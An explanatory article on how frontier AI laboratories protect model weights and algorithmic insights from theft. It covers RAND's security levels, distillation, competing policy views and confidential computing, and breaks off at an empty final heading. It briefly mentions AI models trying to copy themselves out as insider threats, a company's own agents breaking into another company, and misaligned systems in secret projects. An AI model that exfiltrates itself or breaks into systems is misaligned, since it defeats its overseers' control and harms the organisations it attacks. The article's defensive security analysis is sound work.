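# Information security at frontier AI laboratories: whether defence can outpace espionage, and what would change if it did

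## What AI laboratories protect, and from whom

Information security at AI laboratories means keeping AI models, and the knowledge of how to build them, from unauthorised people. It matters most at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models that are at or near the highest level of capability. These companies spend very large sums on computing, data and staff. A rival firm or foreign state that copied the results would save much of that expense, and possibly years of work.

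A laboratory's research produces two main things to protect, model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Laboratories also protect training data, customer records and much else, but most of the argument about espionage concerns weights and insights, which need quite different protection.

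### Weights and insights as targets

Weights are large, which gives a defender something to watch for. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers), stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that takes about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A developer can also keep the file in a small number of data centres, and most people who use a model only send in text and get text back, so they never need to read the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND gave reasons of this kind for concentrating on weights, and later work takes much of its vocabulary from that report.

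RAND's other reason was the value of the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and anyone rebuilding either from scratch would also need the data and the methods. A thief with the weights needs only computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the file itself. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and, as Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, can remove the model's safety training.

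Algorithmic insights are far less bulky than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, includes among them new ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it cheaply. Some are engineering systems of tens of thousands of lines of code, which are hard to steal. Others fit in a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. According to the study, there is no strong correlation between how much an insight is worth and how easy it is to protect.

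Insights are also scattered across researchers' own machines, design documents, messages, slides and people's heads. The commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #192* in October 2026 that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace messaging system, through flaws in third-party products. His account does not mention weights, and a file of terabytes is unlikely to be kept in a messaging system, but researchers are likely to discuss what has worked recently there.

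A thief might want a training method rather than a finished model because better methods greatly reduce the computing power that training requires. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights can be used at once, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any. A criminal gang might therefore profit from stolen weights and have no use for a training method except to sell it, while a large rival developer might prefer the method. The two assets overlap somewhat, since someone who has the weights can work out part of the methods behind them.

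A third route, distillation, needs no break-in. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which it can obtain as a paying customer. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, OpenAI alleged in 2026 that people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had taken part in a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, and said that the operators had not compromised any database. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, even if a laboratory guarded its weights and insights perfectly, rivals could still extract some of its models' capabilities through the product it sells.

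### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring someone closer to stealing the weights. The methods fall into nine groups, including software flaws, stolen credentials, physical entry, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of staff. Strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another, since even flawless software would not stop a bribed employee.

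The experts scored how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed against an average technology company with only ordinary protections. They rated eight of the 38 methods as probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for the leading state agencies. A company that prepares only for the attackers it usually faces would have no reason to defend against those eight.

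RAND then sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attacker grade with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has all the protections of the three levels below it.

| Level | Size of the operation (upper limit) | Example of an attacker | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
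| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor authentication on staff accounts |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | A criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee | Multi-party authorisation: no one person can carry out a sensitive action alone |
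| 4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

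The steps between categories are uneven: from OC4 to OC5, the staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the top level, uses the same description of the adversary: about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. As RAND notes, states develop tools once and use them many times, so the extra cost of stealing one model may be much lower than the $1 billion total suggests.

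By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. Whether AI companies are among the few OC5 targets depends on how much states think the models are worth. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research, where an attacker would gain the means of making further progress as well as a product. They also count AI models that try to copy themselves out as insider threats. RAND adds that a developer whose own country's intelligence services operate on home soil will find its weights significantly harder to protect than the scale implies.

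The scale summarises the judgement of RAND's experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement. It says a system at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Higher levels also require more redundancy, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the strongest attackers will probably know of flaws that nobody else has found.

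For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attackers.

### Where the laboratories stand

No laboratory publishes its security level in a form that outsiders can check, so estimates are informed guesses. Thiergart gave one in a talk in May 2025. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants laboratories to have the option of SL5, and she talks to their security staff. She estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower.

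Thiergart is well placed to know, though she also leads an effort that exists because present security is too weak, and she gave no breakdown by company. Her estimate may even have been generous, since she said in the same talk that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's example measures for SL2 include keeping weights exclusively on servers, so a laboratory with weights on researchers' machines had not fully implemented SL2.

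SL2 does not account for insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. If Thiergart was right that a typical laboratory in spring 2025 was between SL2 and SL3, it could expect to stop an opportunistic attack by a lone professional hacker. It could not count on stopping a well-organised criminal group or one of its own employees, and stopping a serious state operation would require security one or two levels above SL3.

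That was eighteen months ago, and the companies have grown a great deal since. Later evidence is mainly about the two ends of the scale. At the lower end, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the basic measures that protect insights. At the upper end, RAND held in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues described the aim as making SL5 available as an option by 2028 or 2029, and some of what it requires, such as new buildings and new security features in chips, takes years to arrange. It seems safe to say that no laboratory was at SL5 in the spring of 2026. It is much less clear where each of them stood between SL2 and SL4.

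### The public record on theft

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by about thirty governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases, someone with permitted access appears to have passed the file on, which is closer to a breach of trust than to espionage.

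On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Alper, Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to weights, and for the measures each company takes against them. He argued that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead. Alper added that few cases of stolen weights are known. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

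A full public answer may not come. Another group of members, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 about other security failures. According to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies supplied some information, but neither supplied what the members had asked for. Even a frank reply to Khanna could cover only the attempts a company had noticed.

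Thefts do come to light elsewhere in the industry. Fireworks, which hosts AI models for other businesses and is not a frontier developer, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders reached datasets and other AI-related data. UNN, relaying Bloomberg in part, reports in *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* that in some cases they also reached partly built models. Investigators attributed the first breach to a known criminal group that was after money.

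The Fireworks case helps to show how far the lack of reported thefts of frontier weights is evidence that none have happened. Criminals often reveal a theft by demanding a ransom or selling what they took, and someone who leaks a model for fun puts it online. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the state can run its copy in private for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone then announces it, and a company that markets itself as a safe custodian has little wish to do so.

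Suppose that, before looking at the record, we put the chance that some state had already stolen a frontier model at 30 per cent. If such a theft had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the absence of any report should lower that estimate to about 4 per cent. If it had only a 20 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 26 per cent. These figures are invented, but RAND's interviews suggest that the lower chance of exposure is closer to the truth for the most capable attackers. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against theft by hobbyists and gangs, but poor evidence against theft by intelligence agencies.

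The alleged distillation campaigns, however, are some evidence that stolen weights are not in wide commercial use. Distillation takes effort and yields an imperfect copy, and a Chinese developer that already had the weights of the leading American models would have less need of it. The campaigns are weaker evidence against the possibility that an intelligence service holds a copy and has not shared it. The record is even less useful for judging whether insights have been stolen, since a rival who adopts a stolen technique looks much like one who thought of it independently.

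## Four views of what better security can do

The public record cannot show whether states have already stolen frontier weights or insights, so much of the argument about laboratory security starts from assumptions about what an intelligence service can do, what companies will pay for, how rivals catch up, and who gets to see what happens inside a secured laboratory. Four positions recur, and some of the best-known advocates hold parts of two or three.

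### Secure the laboratories first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first full statement of this view in 2024, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do people's intellectual work, perhaps as early as 2027, and its successors to determine which country is militarily strongest. A finished model is a file, and if China copied it, the United States would have paid to develop its rival's model as well as its own. He most fears a theft just before AI systems take over AI research. Even a country that had been far behind could then immediately use the stolen model to develop its successor, and the American lead (the time a follower needs to reach what the leader has now) would vanish.

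In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that current model weights were hardly worth stealing. He worried more about leaked insights, because the laboratories were already working out the methods that AGI would need. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year (half an order of magnitude). A rival without those methods would need ten times the computing power to keep up after two years, and a hundred times after four. He also estimated that American export controls on chips perhaps tripled costs for Chinese laboratories, so one year's leaked insights could cancel their effect. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether he was right.

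Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that strict security would slow American research too much. He replies that the country is better off keeping its secrets at 90 per cent of the speed than having everything stolen at full speed. He grants that a single company has no such incentive, since a 10 per cent slowdown hurts it against domestic competitors that accept none. He adds that the government will eventually impose a security crackdown, and that a sudden one will slow research more than a gradual one.

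Aschenbrenner thinks a slight lead would be dangerous, so he is not reassured when others say that the United States would stay slightly ahead even if its secrets leaked. With a lead of one or two months, rather than one or two years, a country could not stop for six months to make a powerful system safe. China might also build data centres and power stations faster, in which case drawing level by stealing a model could be enough for it to win. Russia, Iran and North Korea can steal files too.

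Aschenbrenner takes his historical example from the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check his result against. The German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

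The case for starting now is that some defences take years to build. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. If American security came to depend on such protection tomorrow, he says, the country would be years away from having it. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models without training them, then full-scale government-owned data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

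He also doesn't expect companies to close the gap themselves. A company bears only part of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that do not.

Nevo asks for the option of SL5, to be used only if necessary, and argues that having the option does not slow anything down. The SL5 Task Force shares this aim. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says the group wants American laboratories to be able to switch SL5 on within three to six months of choosing to. It also warns that on the default path AI will probably automate its own research before anyone reaches SL5. Having SL5 only as an option avoids much of the complaint that security slows work down, at least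 until someone uses it. But a company would have to recognise, three to six months ahead, that it was about to have a model worth an all-out attack.

Advocates of security first disagree on what it requires. Aschenbrenner wants isolated data centres, researchers working in sealed rooms, security clearances, constant monitoring and rigid separation of projects. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to single digits. Thiergart considers several of these measures unworkable. In her 2025 talk, she said that American clearances take too long, that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert. Many of these engineers are not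 American citizens, and she would rather invent new ways of vetting them than lose them.

Thiergart also argues that a country needs security even after losing its lead. If China caught up, each side would have more to gain from sabotaging the other's training, and a laboratory that lost a few weeks just as AI research was becoming automated might never make up the lost time.

By 2026 a milder form of the view had reached ordinary policy advice. After Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release, Rosen and Covino responded in *After Mythos* with ten recommendations to the White House. Protecting weights and other strategic assets comes first, but the steps they ask for are modest: faster work on standards for high-security data centres, a small pilot to find out what secure operation costs, and voluntary threat detection with the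 National Security Agency.

Jacob Coxon gave the most alarming version in October 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he resigned from Anthropic in September. He said on a podcast that he was 90 per cent sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He produced no evidence, as World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* points out, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) reports that Coxon accused no individual, said he did not want a witch-hunt, and admitted that he was no specialist in security procedures. He did say that people inside the companies talk about the subject, sometimes as a joke.

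Coxon wants the companies to vet their staff, and he expects, with some regret, that a ban on Chinese citizens will follow. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he also argues that if China can break in whenever it likes, an American lead will not last, and slowing the American laboratories would slow China too. Someone can therefore accept all the claims about espionage and conclude that the race should be slowed.

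### Determined states will get in

A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose any one of RAND's 38 attack methods were enough to steal the weights, and a very good laboratory had cut each method's chance of success to 2 per cent. An attacker who tried all 38 would still succeed about 54 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the assumptions favour the attacker, since many of the methods only bring a thief closer to the weights and a defender who notices one attempt can prepare for the next. If a thief has to get through several independent layers in succession, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each layer, so it falls with every layer added. This is why RAND calls for eight layers at SL5. The disagreement is partly about whether any real organisation has layers that fail independently.

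The other half of the argument concerns money and time. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. A Reuters report in The Indian Express quotes him alongside five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said employees had been raising security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo on the danger in 2023.

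OpenAI answers that it is among the most heavily targeted organisations in the world and invests accordingly. One of the report's sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. If so, DePue's remark is too strong as a general rule, because a frightened company does give up some speed. The sceptic would point out that the move came after a summer in which the company's own agents had broken into another company, and after outside researchers had got into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

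Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) turned this line of thought into dated forecasts. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and follows the version in which the United States and China race. Dean split RAND's scale into separate levels for weights and insights. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attacker of the matching grade from stealing them within two months. It reaches a level for insights if it can limit the leak to one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's research.

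| Leading American company in Dean's forecast | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security level for insights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to the main insights | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, spies or people under coercion | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

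In Dean's scenario, AI companies do little to improve security in 2025, because open Chinese models are close behind and broad access to weights helps the companies' own researchers. They move to level 3 in 2026, once their models begin to speed up AI research and a lead starts to compound. This is too late to stop China from stealing the most advanced American model early in 2027. The US government finds out within a month and steps in. The company then makes security a top priority and takes about a year to go from level 3 to level 5 for weights. Insights take longer to protect, because one may amount to only a kilobyte, which a person can memorise. Dean's text puts the highest level for insights in 2028, slightly later than his table does. The company reaches that level only by cutting the number of people who know anything important, which is possible because AI has taken over most of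 their work.

So Dean sees some hope for defence, but in his forecast it arrives after the theft that motivates it. That theft remains a prediction, and at least one of his intermediate steps now looks doubtful. He expected China to start merging its AI companies into a national effort around mid-2026, but ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count relayed by NDTV. These launches do not rule out some quiet centralisation, but they are hardly a sign of it.

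Dean also drew on small polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without government help and either a legal requirement or strong incentives. Fifteen disagreed that reaching SL5 would take less than six months with a budget of more than $100 billion. People who attend such workshops probably already take the threat seriously, so the polls are better evidence of what this group believes than of what will happen.

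In January 2025 ten participants estimated a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project, picked to avoid spies and coerced people, would still include at least one. If each researcher carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about one in 280, and a workforce of 1,000 would have a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one such person. Coxon's 90 per cent is therefore roughly what these participants' guesses would imply, but this agreement does not make it better founded.

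A harder version of the view, in line with the most pessimistic of RAND's experts, is that SL5 will never arrive. Besides the technical doubt, the isolation and control over suppliers that SL5 requires are so inconvenient that a company may build something weaker and call it SL5. Someone who accepts this would assume that a rival state will get whatever the leader has if it wants it badly enough. Instead of trying to prevent theft, they would put their effort into agreements between states, defences against misuse, or not building certain models at all.

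### Theft does not set the gap

One view is that theft plays only a small part in the race between America and China. Aschenbrenner responds to one version of it, that America would stay ahead despite leaks, and Thiergart addresses another, that security may not matter if China is catching up anyway. A follower can also learn by reading published research, hiring people who have done the work, studying open-weight models, training on the outputs of closed ones, and doing its own research. Better protection of model weights affects none of these. If they explain most of the follower's progress, even perfect security would add little to the leader's lead and would be hard to justify on that ground. Defenders of open-weight models can use this argument, because it implies that a country gives up little by publishing.

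Most of the supporting facts come from people who want more security. Aschenbrenner attributes the quality of the open models of 2024 to laboratories having published almost everything until a couple of years earlier. He also says friends told him that the Chinese company ByteDance tried to recruit practically everyone on the author list of Google's Gemini paper. Thiergart thinks China has a much larger pool of talent. Coxon attributes a significant part of Chinese progress to distillation. In Dean's forecast, China is only about six months behind before it steals any weights.

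The hiring route is hard to close because many top AI researchers are immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo, cited in World Journal's piece on Coxon, found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 per cent from the United States. A laboratory that shut out researchers from China to protect its secrets would lose staff it needs, and some of them might go to work for competitors.

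Aschenbrenner replies that the past is a poor guide here, because laboratories have stopped publishing their advances and academic research no longer matters much at the frontier. He therefore expects the leaders to pull away from everyone else unless their secrets leak. Dean put Chinese laboratories about six months behind in April 2025, and Rosen and Covino put them seven to eight months behind in 2026. The estimates probably rest on different methods, but they do not suggest that anyone has pulled far away. A steady gap could mean either that Chinese laboratories are keeping up by their own efforts or that they are using leaked American secrets.

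Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90 per cent with nothing assumes a follower that makes no progress without theft. In general, security increases the lead when theft adds more to the follower's progress than security takes from the leader's. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader makes 12 months' progress in a year, or 10.8 if it accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for security. A follower that relied entirely on theft would match the leader's 12 months if the laboratories were open and make no progress if they were secure, so security would add 10.8 months to the lead. But if the follower could make 11 months' progress unaided and 12 with theft, security would slow it by only one month while slowing the leader by 1.2, and the lead would shrink slightly.

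Even someone sure that the second kind is closer to the truth has reasons to guard weights. Terrorists and poor states cannot do their own frontier research, so theft might be their only way to get a model without safeguards. The argument applies mainly to the race between leading projects.

### Locked laboratories carry dangers of their own

Good security also keeps out people who might notice a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, makes this case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that the public typically learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects a longer delay for AGI because companies will by then have stronger security and share less information internally, and fewer people will need to know about a project that uses AI to do its research. He also expects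 the project's leaders to stay silent for fear that disclosure would anger the public, spur competitors to move faster or bring an order to stop.

In that situation a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the newest systems can be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Outside experts could check the reasoning, but any of them might leak secrets, so the better the project guards its secrets, the less likely it is to invite them. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system that is misaligned, meaning that it has aims or flaws its makers did not intend, while the people in charge believe that all is well. If they turn out to be right, he worries that the same few people would control a system that could help them take over the government, and that even well-meaning people might use it to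 escape blame for risks they had taken earlier.

He does not expect the White House to act as a check. A company that brings the president in early and asks for help keeping the technology from China gives him a reason to see a later whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims, and would hesitate to share them with many experts.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was the greater danger, because news of each advance would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was going on whether or not the American public did. He also cites the bomb project, but draws the opposite lesson from Aschenbrenner, because the project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

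His proposal is much narrower than publishing everything. Companies would report their best internal results once their systems passed set scores. They would publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that their systems are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to models still in internal use. Companies would keep the weights secure, because he does not want terrorists to have them. He admits that hostile parties would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm, since the most capable foreign services will already know most of them.

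That last step holds only if the second view is true, or nearly true. If a laboratory could keep its work secret from a foreign service, that service would learn something new from the laboratory's public reports. The offer of access also creates a risk that Kokotajlo does not discuss. With ten thousand outside accounts on an unreleased model, a rival would have many chances to collect outputs for distillation, and monitoring would have to be good enough to stop it.

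*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related criticism of the language of security itself. It argues that Aschenbrenner's account of a national struggle helps create the world it claims to describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that the twentieth century failed to remove existential threats because they were habitually treated as matters of national defence rather than as threats to humanity as a whole. A government that came to see AI laboratories as weapons plants would be inclined to guard them as such, and its rivals would draw conclusions from that. Aschenbrenner could answer that the rivals are coming regardless of what he writes, a point on which he and Kokotajlo roughly agree.

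### Which views fit together

The first two views are mostly compatible. Aschenbrenner, Nevo and Dean all think that competition keeps companies from protecting themselves and that only government help will stop a top-priority state operation. They disagree about whether that help can come before the theft. Only the stronger claim, that labs will never reach SL5, contradicts the programme of Nevo and the SL5 Task Force. Even if that claim is true, SL3 or SL4 could still protect against criminals and ordinary state operations.

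The first and fourth views are partly compatible. Kokotajlo wants weights locked away and facts about capabilities and risks made public, and a company can do both. The two views conflict over insights. Aschenbrenner would protect these by reducing the number of people who know them and watching those people closely, whereas Kokotajlo wants more people to know enough to judge whether a system is safe. A good safety case may have to explain how the system was built.

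Someone who thinks determined states will get in can agree with Kokotajlo, because secrecy then hides the laboratory from its own public but hardly at all from its adversaries. Someone who thinks theft does not determine the gap can also agree, because openness then risks little. But only the first would expect the American lead to grow if somebody invented cheap and perfect security.

The sharpest disagreement, between the first and third views, is over the lead. Thiergart's point about sabotage and Nevo's about flaws planted for wartime use would still hold even if advocates of security lost that argument.

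### Where the views part

Nine questions divide them.

1. Can encryption protect weights while a model is running, even from people who operate the machines? If it can, an attacker loses many of the ways in on which the second view depends.
2. Can a data centre limit who reads the weights, and how much data leaves, tightly enough that copying them takes longer than they stay valuable? Aschenbrenner and Nevo need this to be possible in time, and Dean expects it to come late.
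3. Can a company protect ideas that its researchers carry in their heads? Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Dean thinks that at least one spy would probably remain among 200.
4. Does AI help attackers or defenders more? Nevo fears that defenders will adopt it more slowly. In Dean's forecast, AI surveillance eventually makes the highest level of protection for insights possible.
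5. What does a thief gain from weights or insights, beyond what a rival can get through publications, hiring and distillation? The third view depends mainly on the answer.
6. How much development speed does security cost? Aschenbrenner speaks of 10 per cent, while Thiergart thinks that the usual government measures would cost far more than the industry can bear.
7. What do outsiders lose sight of when a laboratory locks its doors, and can it show them enough about risk without giving away its methods? Kokotajlo says that it can.
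8. Does the fear of theft make rivals race harder, or does a secure lead let the leader slow down? Aschenbrenner hopes for the second. Kokotajlo expects a race either way, and proposals to deter rivals by threatening sabotage depend on how each side would respond.
9. Does strong security favour a few large projects, or one under government control? Aschenbrenner thinks that the government must take part, and Kokotajlo fears what a small group of executives and officials would do with the result.

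## Encrypting model weights

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. A thief needs both the encrypted file and the key, so a developer can keep the file in fairly ordinary storage and concentrate on guarding the key. But a common type of key is only 32 bytes long, compared with perhaps 2 terabytes for the weights. Someone could copy the key onto a scrap of paper, so once the encrypted file has leaked, the size of the weights no longer makes them hard to steal.

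### From disk to chip

A weight file moves from a data centre's storage across a network to a server, then into the fast memory of accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards institute NIST, describes these layers and the links between accelerators within a rack and between racks.

The developer encrypts the stored weights with one key and then encrypts that key with a second. The second key stays in a key management system, a service that decides who may use it. The sender and receiver add their own encryption when the weights travel over a network. For traffic between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encrypting devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Encryption in storage and in transit is routine and adds little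 overhead, because the weights don't have to be readable at either stage.

Weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because the chip has to multiply the actual numbers. On an ordinary server, the weights are unencrypted in main memory and on the links to the accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them there with enough privileges: the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), another customer, or someone with physical access to the machine. Confidential computing closes most of these gaps by using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator during processing.

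| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Server with confidential computing | Who holds the key in the confidential case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted | The key management system |
| Network to the server | Encrypted | Encrypted | The two ends of the connection |
| Server's main memory | Readable | Encrypted | The processor |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Readable | Encrypted | The processor and the accelerator |
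| Accelerator's memory | Readable | Closed to the rest of the machine | The accelerator, if it encrypts this memory |
| Accelerator's computing cores | Readable | Readable | No key is in use |
| Links between accelerators in a server | Readable | Encrypted on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips | The accelerators |

Experts differ on whether the accelerator's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say it is, and so does *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines. Thiergart and colleagues say the data there is unencrypted, but the chip prevents the rest of the machine from reading it. A remote intruder cannot read the memory in either case, but the difference matters if someone can open the server and get at the chip.

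### How the key reaches the chip

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for running a model so that neither the cloud provider nor an intruder on its machines can copy it.

1. The developer and the cloud provider agree on a small program that loads and runs models. It contains no secrets, so both can inspect its source code. They compute a fingerprint of the finished program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
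2. The server starts the program in an isolated environment. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory, switches off debugging tools and leaves one narrow channel to the outside.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed proof of what software it is running. This contains the program's fingerprint and a temporary public key that the program has just created. Anyone can lock a message with that public key, but only the program can unlock it.
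4. The key management system checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it locks the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. The server's other software carries the message but cannot read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the isolated environment, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them across. The accelerator decrypts them internally.

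NVIDIA's accelerators produce their own attestation, and each needs a processor that also supports confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter variant in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the processor passes on encrypted data it cannot read.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the chipmaker AMD's version of the technology, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved program has a bug that leaks weights, it will still pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want each party to build the program from source and compare the results, because an attacker who controlled the only build machine could tamper with the approved program. The developer must also withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could run one and receive the key.

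The developer also has to decide where to put the key management system. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account there could change the rules to gain access. A system on the developer's own machines avoids that, though it is hard to build well. The third choice is to create the key inside the isolated environment and never let it out, which RAND's SL4 and SL5 in effect require. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

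These measures protect the model only while it answers users. An attacker could still steal an unprotected backup or a readable copy left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two remedies: destroying the readable copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or training the model in isolated environments so that even the developer never holds it in readable form.

### The slowdown

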